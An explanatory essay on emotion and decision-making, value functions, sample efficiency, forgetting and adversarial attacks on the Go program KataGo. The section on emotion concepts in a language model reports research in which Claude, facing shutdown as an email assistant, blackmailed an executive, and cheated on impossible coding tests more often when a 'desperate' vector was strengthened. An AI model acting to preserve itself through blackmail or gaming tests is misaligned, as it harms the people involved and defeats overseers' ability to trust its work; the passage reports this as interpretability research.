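In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio writes about a patient he calls Elliot. Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error* describes Elliot as the case that started Damasio's theorising. Elliot had a successful career until surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with frontal tissue it had damaged. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a set of documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture that failed, and went through two divorces. He talked about all this calmly, as if it had happened to someone else.

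Elliot is almost certainly the patient scientific papers call E.V.R. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that E.V.R. had a perfect score on a card-sorting test that requires working out an unstated rule and noticing when it changes. He also did about as well as healthy people when researchers asked him to solve hypothetical social problems and ethical dilemmas. He could evidently say what a sensible person would do, but he kept acting differently in his own life.

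Patients like him have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, noted that their knowledge, language, attention and short-term memory were normal but their emotional reactions were not. He inferred that the loss of emotion was an important part of why they made poor decisions.

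A somatic marker is a bodily reaction that labels an option as good or bad. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance who never repays her. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and how she felt. Years later someone similar proposes a deal, and the link brings back part of the old reaction, perhaps a tightening in the stomach. She can reject the deal at once and compare the remaining options. Without such markers, all the options look about equally good, and a person has to reason through each one. Damasio thought this explained why his patients were so slow and made so many mistakes.

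The body does not have to react each time, because the brain can imitate the reaction. Damasio also thought that markers often work unconsciously, and that many everyday decisions involve no feeling. So even in his theory, the useful part is the quick evaluation, whether or not anyone feels it. A machine could in principle make the same kind of evaluation without feeling anything.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

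The patients' trouble was obvious in daily life, but no laboratory test detected it. Bechara and colleagues therefore invented a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays money, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ or that the game stops after 100 cards.

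| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | frequent, $1,250 in total | rare but large, $1,250 in total | frequent, $250 in total | rare but larger, $250 in total |
| Net result of ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a hundred cards from the tempting decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while a hundred from the modest decks would earn $2,500.

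The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage also tried all the decks at first, but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain injury in general did not explain the difference. E.V.R. did no better when retested a month later, a day after that, and then after six months, while healthy players improved with practice.

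Greed or indifference to punishment could have explained the patients' behavior. To check, the researchers reversed the game so that the penalties came immediately and the larger rewards came later. The immediate penalties now seemed to put the patients off. This fits neither explanation, and the researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind.

In 1997 the same group also measured tiny changes in players' sweating. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) summarise the results in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. Healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose a risky card, before they could explain which decks were good. The patients did not sweat in this way, and several of them kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad.

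### What the players knew

The 1997 study became famous because it suggested that people's bodies respond to what is happening before they consciously understand it. But the researchers judged what players knew by asking them to describe what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when answering such open questions, especially things they are not yet sure of.

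Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked much more specific questions. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, 20 students rated each deck and named the one they would pick if they had to stay with it. They also estimated each deck's usual gain, how often it brought a loss and how large the losses were. From these answers the researchers could calculate what a player ought to expect:

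$$\text{expected net per card} = \text{gain} - \frac{\text{losses in ten cards}}{10} \times \text{average loss}$$

A player who says that deck A pays $100 per card, with five losses averaging $250 in every ten cards, should expect to lose an average of $25 per card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25), which is the correct figure.

At every stage, most players could identify a deck that had served them well so far, and they identified such decks more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also say which decks were better and give supporting figures. One exception was a student who played more or less at random, and another gave poor figures but could explain in words what was wrong with the bad decks. Unconscious markers were therefore not needed to explain how healthy people play.

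Bechara and colleagues replied that, in their hypothesis, an emotional signal helps people act on what they know, so it had never required players to be unaware of which decks were bad. The patients who recognised the bad decks but kept choosing them seemed to lack that signal. Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured sweating.

This is a fair defence against the 2004 experiment, but Maia and McClelland (2005) had a different explanation for why the patients did badly. In the original game, the $100 decks look better at the start because their heavy losses come later. Players have to form a preference and then reverse it, which people with this kind of damage also find difficult in other tests. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards to remove the early advantage, and their patients then did about as well as healthy players. If a lack of somatic markers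 had caused the patients to fail, they should have failed in both versions.

Bechara and colleagues argue that reversing a preference itself needs an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland reply that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, which helps select actions, so a signal need not travel through the body and back. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, also rejects an important role for bodily feedback. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) measured players' sweating and knowledge, and found that their improvement followed what they knew rather than a difference in their bodily reactions.

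The card game is therefore weak evidence for somatic markers. The patients' lives are stronger evidence, since people like Elliot did lose normal emotion and good judgement together. But the damaged region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and a tumour can damage several of them at once. Elliot's loss of emotion may have ruined his decisions, or the injury may have caused both problems separately.

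Emotions can also make decisions worse. Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave people 20 chances to keep a dollar or stake it on a coin toss that returned either nothing or $2.50. Staking it was the better choice because the toss returned $1.25 on average. Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain staked the dollar in about 84% of rounds, and healthy players in only about 58%. The healthy players became more cautious after losing, although a lost toss has no effect on the next one.

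### Judging an option before the outcome

Whatever role the body plays, the quick evaluation that Damasio described closely resembles the value function, which also estimates how good a situation is before the outcome is known. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this comparison in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He recalled reading about a man much like Elliot who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that people may need them to get anything done.

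One common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, does not use a value function. It compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. Before some rescaling, every step in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, and every step in a failed one gets −0.25. A good idea in a failed attempt therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it.

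A value function estimates the chance of success at each step, so it can tell good steps from bad ones. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at step 300, the prediction error at that step is −0.4, and training can discourage the action taken there. Sutskever compares this to chess, where a player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

He said that value functions do not play a very prominent part in current AI training. He expects that to change, and he thinks that anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, only more slowly. KataGo already has a value function, and OpenAI used one in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

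Human feelings apply to far more situations than a machine's value function. KataGo's value function is useless outside Go, and developers usually discard a language model's value function after training. Sutskever gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, who can already sense how badly it is going without a teacher awarding points. The same person has some sense of whether a conversation or a career is going well. Sutskever thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, but he admits that they can mislead. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide where food is plentiful.

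### Keeping the body in balance

An animal usually has several needs at once and must decide which comes first. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe this mathematically. "Homeostatic" refers to the way a body keeps quantities such as water, energy and temperature near their ideal levels. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, their theory treats each quantity as one dimension of a space. The drive, *D*, is the distance between the body's current state, *H*, and its ideal state. An event is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

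$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 3 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from having the right amount of both is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A meal that supplies 4 units of energy reduces the distance to 3, for a reward of 2. A drink that supplies 3 units of water would instead reduce it to 4, for a reward of 1, so the animal should eat first. If it then eats the same meal again, it has 4 units too much energy and the distance returns to 5, for a reward of −2. The value of food therefore changes with the state of the body, as the value of salt did for the rats that nibbled the lever.

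Keramati and Gutkin proved that collecting as much of this reward as possible is equivalent to keeping the body as stable as possible. The proof is short. Add up all future rewards, discounted by *γ* at each step, and rearrange:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal cannot change its present state, *H*₀, so it can only increase the total by reducing its future distances from the ideal. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the body starts and ends, so a route through near-starvation would be as good as a comfortable one.

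The equations do not require a living body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines the same principle with neural networks, and an engineer could apply that principle to a robot's battery charge and motor temperature. Most current AI products have no such needs. A language model does not have to interrupt a coding task because it is running low on something, unless its developers limit its time or cost. This difference is real for now, but it comes from what people have chosen to build.

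### Curiosity

People also do things that bring no immediate benefit, because they are interested or because they are bored with what they have. A program that learns only from points lacks these motives, which is a serious problem when points are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to get past ladders, ropes and a moving skull before scoring any points, and DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored zero.

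Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) added a curiosity reward, which is a bonus for reaching something new. They used two neural networks. One had random weights that never changed, and it turned each screen *s* into a list of numbers, *f(s)*. The other learned to predict those numbers, and the size of its error became the bonus:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\,\lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

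Here *f̂(s)* is the prediction and *β* sets the weight of the curiosity bonus. The second network has trained many times on familiar screens, so its error there is small. When the program enters a new room, the error is large, and so is the bonus. With this addition, the program beat the average human score without any demonstrations of human play.

Some other curiosity rewards give a program credit for failing to predict what will happen next. A well-known problem is that randomness can distract these programs from exploring, as happened when researchers placed a television showing random pictures in a virtual maze and the next picture was always a surprise. People are better at ignoring things that are unpredictable but teach them nothing. Even so, engineers can add a drive to explore with one extra term in the reward.

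### Emotion concepts in a language model

Engineers designed the curiosity bonus, but language models seem to have picked up something related to emotion without anyone designing it. This is probably because a network that represents fear and anger can more easily predict what a frightened or angry character will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such representations in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

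The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and told it never to use the word. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. For "desperate", this gives a pattern of activity, or vector, that is typical of desperation and not of emotional stories in general. The vectors also responded to meaning in new text. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' response changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the sentence changed.

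To test whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted them while the model was working. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. With that gain, the model would pick the activity about 77% of the time over one that had started with the same rating. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, so the model would pick the activity only about 15% of the time.

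In one test of bad behaviour, the model was an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Adding a large amount of "angry" made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage, much as anger can ruin a person's plans.

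In another test, the model had to write code to pass tests that were impossible to pass without cheating. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed and fell once it found a way to cheat. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they strengthened it, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its text. This activity does some of what Damasio expected of an unconscious marker, because it tracks how badly the task is going and changes what the model does.

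Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, also set aside the question of whether it feels anything, but they think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They argue that an emotion must involve interpreting a situation flexibly and then reorganising how the whole system works. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue that Claude's emotion patterns only change what it is likely to write, as any other part of the context would. They add that the same human emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept than like fear itself.

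Their point about consistency is good, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector even if the activity varied a lot from one story to the next. Their other objection is weaker. The network's computation does have a fixed structure, as they say, but the weight a language model gives to each earlier part of a text depends on what the text contains. An emotion pattern could therefore change which parts the model weights most. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure this, although moving from honest work to cheating is a larger change than a different choice of words.

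The clearest difference between Claude's emotion vectors and human emotion is how long the states last. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, and the sadness keeps affecting what seems worth doing. Claude's vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the feelings of the user, fictional characters and the assistant. The model can use earlier text to activate the same pattern again, so it may not need a lasting internal state to behave consistently. Neither paper tested whether this can replace a lasting mood, which can keep one problem at the top of a person's priorities for weeks.

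## How much experience do people and machines need to learn something new?

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are commonly thought to need only a handful of experiences where machines need millions. The gap is very large in Go. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a professional can play about five games a day, so AlphaZero's 21 million training games would take a person 11,500 years. At the same rate, KataGo's 4.2 million games would take 2,300 years. More careful comparisons use Atari video games, which researchers can give to people who have never played them.

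### 926 hours against two

The DeepMind program that scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* is known as DQN. It learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, starting from scratch on each one, and reached human level or better on 29. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, looked at how much practice this took. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, and an Atari shows 60 frames a second:

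$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 3{,}600} \approx 926 \text{ hours}$$

DQN played each game for the equivalent of almost 39 days without a break. The professional games tester who provided the human scores practised each game for about two hours, but had probably played some of them before. DQN therefore had about 460 times as much experience, and it also went over each frame about eight more times.

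*Frostbite* was one of DQN's worst games. The player hops across drifting ice floes to build an igloo and must enter it before time runs out. Even after extensive practice, DQN scored less than 10% of what the tester did. An improved version scored below 3.5% of the tester's score after two hours, 46% after 231 hours, and eventually 83%. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both then beat the tester's average within 20 minutes.

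### Machines with two hours of practice

Researchers responded with a benchmark called Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours. Scores are usually on a scale where random play counts as 0 and the human tester as 1:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

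In 2021, EfficientZero, a program by Ye and colleagues, became the first to pass the human level on this test. Its mean score was 1.94 and its median was 1.09, where 1 is the human level. It learned from one five-hundredth as much data as DQN.

Most of the improvement came from learning more from each frame. DQN learned only from the score, which often does not change for long stretches. EfficientZero also predicts what will happen next. It turns each screen into a summary of several hundred numbers and predicts the summary that will follow its move. Training corrects the prediction when the real screen arrives. The program can then plan by searching through imagined moves, much as KataGo does with real ones. It also predicts the total reward over a stretch of play instead of the exact moment of each point. In *Pong*, for example, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will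 miss the ball, but hard to predict in which frame.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29. These averages combine very uneven results. In *Breakout*, random play scores 1.7, the tester 30.5 and the program 400.1, for a normalised score of almost 14. In *Private Eye* the program's normalised score was 0.001, and in *Frostbite* it was 0.25. The program beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games.

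A few easy games can inflate the mean, so researchers increasingly report the average of the middle half of the results. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) presents an agent, published in August, that scored 1.07 on this measure and beat the tester in 14 games. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, report 0.96 with a training setting that needs less computation. Their results also suggest that more computing power does not automatically make up for a lack of experience. Making a standard network about five times larger lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72, while averaging the estimates of five separate networks raised it to 0.96.

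The benchmark somewhat favors machines because it leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. On the other hand, these programs start without knowing what an object is, which every human player already knows.

### What people bring to a new game

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited people online to play one of four games that was new to them. Players did better than random play within the first minute, and in three of the four games they reached the level of DeepMind's tester within 15 minutes. The researchers admitted that the comparison with machines was unfair, because people arrive with a working visual system and a DQN-style program has to learn to see.

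People also know what things in games usually mean. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, goal and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version.

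| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins that kill | 6.1 minutes |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoys surround the plain blocks | 7.7 minutes |
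| All the visual clues are hidden | about 20 minutes |

The most useful knowledge was very general. Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that similar-looking things behave alike, helped players more than knowing that keys open doors. When all the visual clues were hidden, players died about 40 times instead of three, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

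In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, and 6,500 once the researchers had disguised the objects. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million either way. Even with the objects disguised, the program needed about 600 times as many key presses as people did. People still had other advantages, such as knowing that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

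Tsividis and colleagues got a different result in *Frostbite*, where blurring the animals made no difference to people's first scores. The two findings are compatible, because the ice, water and igloo were still recognisable, and knowing what a bird is doesn't help much in a game where birds push the player around. Reading the manual helped far more, raising the average first score from 356 to 1,848.

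If prior knowledge explains people's speed, a program with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA. It gets a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and it has built-in ideas about objects, goals and what can happen when two things touch. It then works out the rules by Bayesian inference:

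$$p(\text{rules} \mid \text{observations}) \propto p(\text{observations} \mid \text{rules})\; p(\text{rules})$$

Suppose a learner gives a 50% chance that the player can push a green block, 30% that the block is a wall and 20% that it is deadly. The player walks into the block, and it moves. Only the first possibility predicts this, so its probability rises to 100% after one observation.

Three hundred people and several programs played 90 games. One program, EMPA, started with knowledge that people had written by hand. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, sometimes better and sometimes worse. An improved DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In a puzzle called *Bait*, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the other three. The experiment shows how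 valuable EMPA's handwritten knowledge is, but not how a machine could acquire such knowledge on its own.

### Children's words and a model's words

The gap is even larger in language than in games. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. A language model trained on 10 trillion words receives at least 250,000 times as many.

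Part of this gap is misleading, because language models also learn organic chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages, which three-year-olds do not. A fairer test trains the model on only as many words as a child encounters. In BabyLM, an annual contest described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), researchers train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million.

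*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) tested whether parents' short sentences and frequent repetition make better training data. It found that speech to children was not especially good for training models, and concluded that the child's method of learning is probably much more efficient. But the models had only text. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists other possible explanations for why children need less language than models do: children already have concepts to attach words to, can see and touch what people are talking about, and take part in conversations.

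Children's word learning also speeds up. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, children learn more from each additional stretch of speech than from the one before, but language models do not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. One likely reason is that known words help with new ones. If a child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and a whisk and hears "pass me the whisk", she can guess which object is the whisk. This speeding up is a more interesting difference than the word count because it suggests that the models' method of learning lacks something.

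### Evolution as earlier training

A common reply is that evolution should count as training, since it shaped babies' brains over hundreds of millions of years. Ilya Sutskever partly agreed in his interview with Patel. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but starts with excellent vision, and our ancestors needed to see and move long before there were cars.

Evolution cannot have passed on anything like the trained weights of a large language model, because whatever evolution passes on has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, describing them all would take about 16,000 times as much information as the whole genome can hold, and most of the genome is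 not about the brain.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calls this the genomic bottleneck. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a short rule such as "connect each cell to its neighbours" can specify a great many connections. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) compressed the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and found that, before any further learning, the networks could still perform almost as well as fully trained ones. The genome could also contain a very good learning method, which takes little space. For example, KataGo's training program is tiny compared with all the games it learned from.

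Sutskever thinks the learning method matters more. People also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people may "just have better machine learning, period". This is a good argument against an inherited talent specifically for programming. It is less convincing against inherited abilities in general, since Lake and colleagues point to early ideas of number, space, objects and other people's goals, all of which could help people learn much newer subjects.

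### Learning without changing the weights

A language model with frozen weights can still learn within a session. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can start playing immediately.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 new text games whose rules they had to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The models played each game five or ten times. Without a record of earlier attempts, Claude Opus 5's score fell 5.1 points between its early and late attempts, and Kimi K3's rose 0.3. With complete records, their scores rose 11.4 and 16.9 points. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the records.

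Summaries were sometimes worse than complete records. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one failed combination led a model to write a rule in its summary against many others, including one that would have worked. With the complete record, the model could still have drawn a different conclusion later.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average best score of 80.1. The best human player of each game averaged 84.3, and the top five averaged 75.1. An average player would presumably have done worse than the model. The best people also improved more between attempts, by 7.3 points compared with the model's 5.2, and tried more varied strategies.

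A model can also put what it learns into a program. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes code to play a game, then revises it based on how well it plays. On six Atari games, this code beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after PPO had trained for 100,000 steps. PPO is not designed to learn from so little data, so it is fairly easy to beat at this stage.

### Catastrophic forgetting

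Leaving the weights alone avoids a serious problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. Learning to add two quickly destroyed its ability to add one.

A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose it predicts

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Task A is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 1 and 1 do this. Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training only on B raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1, because the second input is 0. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has risen from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 answer both correctly, and training that alternated between A and B would have reached them.

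The brain seems to alternate in a similar way. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes them with older memories. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had already found that cells in the hippocampus that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Henry Molaison's case is also consistent with the proposal. After surgeons removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could hardly form new memories of events, but he still remembered his childhood.

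People forget too. Christophe Pallier and colleagues (2003) studied adults who were born in Korea and adopted into French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees recognised Korean no better than French people who had never learned it.

DQN's repeated passes over stored frames are an artificial form of replay. Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for an old task:

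$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

*F* measures how much the old task depends on each weight, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect that task. In the two-weight example, with *F* and *λ* equal to 1 and the new task's loss equal to half its squared error, *w*₁ settles at 2. The network is wrong by 1 on both tasks. Larger networks have more spare weights, so these errors are usually smaller.

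A network that keeps learning can also become worse at learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. The August 2026 Atari agent had a related problem. When it learned too often from the same stored experience, a few weights grew much larger than the rest, so the program resets any layer where this goes too far. Children, in contrast, get better at learning words as they learn more of them.

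In 2026, researchers are still working on continual learning, and it is not a standard feature of AI products. Frequent updates like Cursor's are different from a model learning a job over months without losing its other skills. Sutskever told Patel that people rely on continual learning because they start a job without most of the knowledge it needs. He imagines a superintelligence more as a brilliant 15-year-old ready to learn any profession than as a finished expert.

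### Do models generalise worse than people?

In the same interview, Sutskever said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He called this the most fundamental problem. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. In his example, another student practises for 100 hours, does almost as well, and is likely to have the better career. He also described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

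The language data supports him on how much experience learning takes. The best evidence against him comes from *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which compared 32 people with eight language models trained to reason, on simple games whose rules were not explained. Although their weights stayed fixed, most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a new level for the first time. An improved DQN and EfficientZero V2, which does well on Atari, were five to eleven times further from the human pattern on a logarithmic measure.

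People and models played under different conditions. The models read a text description of the screen and got general hints about this kind of game, while people had only 60 seconds for each level. In the main comparison, the best model solved 65% of levels and people solved 75%. The models also benefited less from having already won a level. People typically took 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models took 45 to 88. The models often repeated their first winning route with all its detours, though larger models did this less often.

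Sutskever and Botos's team are partly measuring different things. A reasoning model may learn a new game as quickly as a person, but only after reading more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. People also have earlier experience, from childhood and arguably from evolution, and Dubey's disguised games showed how much slower they are when they can't use it. In simple games that can be put into words, the best models are now close to people in how much experience of the new task they need, but people still need far less when all earlier experience is counted.

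Physical skills are a harder test for machines because there is no internet-sized collection of data on how actions such as tying a shoelace feel. Sutskever said in November 2025 that robots can become dexterous after huge amounts of simulated practice, but that teaching a robot a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it seemed "very out of reach".

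## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

KataGo can get plenty of practice by playing against itself, and in normal play it is well ahead of any human. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest professionals, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start. But since late 2022, researchers have known ways to beat KataGo that rely on moves so bad that a novice could punish them.

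### Capturing a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board. Under the usual computer rules, a player's score is the number of stones they have on the board at the end plus the number of empty intersections that only their stones surround.

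An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. Players may not place a stone where it would have no liberties unless the move captures something, so an opponent can fill a group's only eye as the final, capturing move. If the group has two separate eyes, the opponent can never fill both, so the group is "alive", or safe for the rest of the game. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is "dead" unless it can capture the stones around it first. Good players rarely spend moves removing a dead group, because its owner cannot save it.

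The best-known attack on KataGo exploits this habit. The attacker starts with a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones eventually form a ring. Meanwhile the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between the attacker's inner and outer stones. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the inner group, which usually has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, often taking dozens of stones.

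The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one such game against a later version of KataGo. The outline of the ring was visible by about move 65. KataGo had its last chance to save the ring at move 210 and lost the ring at move 217. Wang and colleagues found that in games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

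### How a learning program found the trick

Wang's team discovered the ring attack by training a second program to find it, not by studying Go. The result is an adversarial policy, a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent blunder rather than to play well in general.

The attacker's network started with random weights and learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it. When searching for a move, a program that trains by self-play can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies. The attacker used KataGo's network instead. The researchers let it run that network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but not look at the network's weights.

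A random player would lose every game against a superhuman one and learn very little. So the attacker first faced an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, the researchers replaced its opponent with a later version. Eventually they gave the latest version more and more search.

The first weakness the attacker found was in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker took a small corner and left some hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed to remove the hopeless stones before counting. The computer rules do not allow for this, so most of KataGo's area counted for nothing and it lost. KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had switched off its features for playing by human conventions,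 so unfamiliar rules do not explain the loss.

This "pass attack" won 99.9% of games against KataGo when it played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers easily stopped the attack by adding a rule to KataGo that forbids passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the procedure against the patched program, and the attacker learned to capture rings of stones.

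Go researchers measure search in visits, the number of positions a program examines before each move. KataGo becomes superhuman at around 64 to 128 visits. At 4,096 it is far stronger than any person, but the ring attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and 72% of another 50 at ten million. With only 50 games, the true value of the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. Ten million visits also take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

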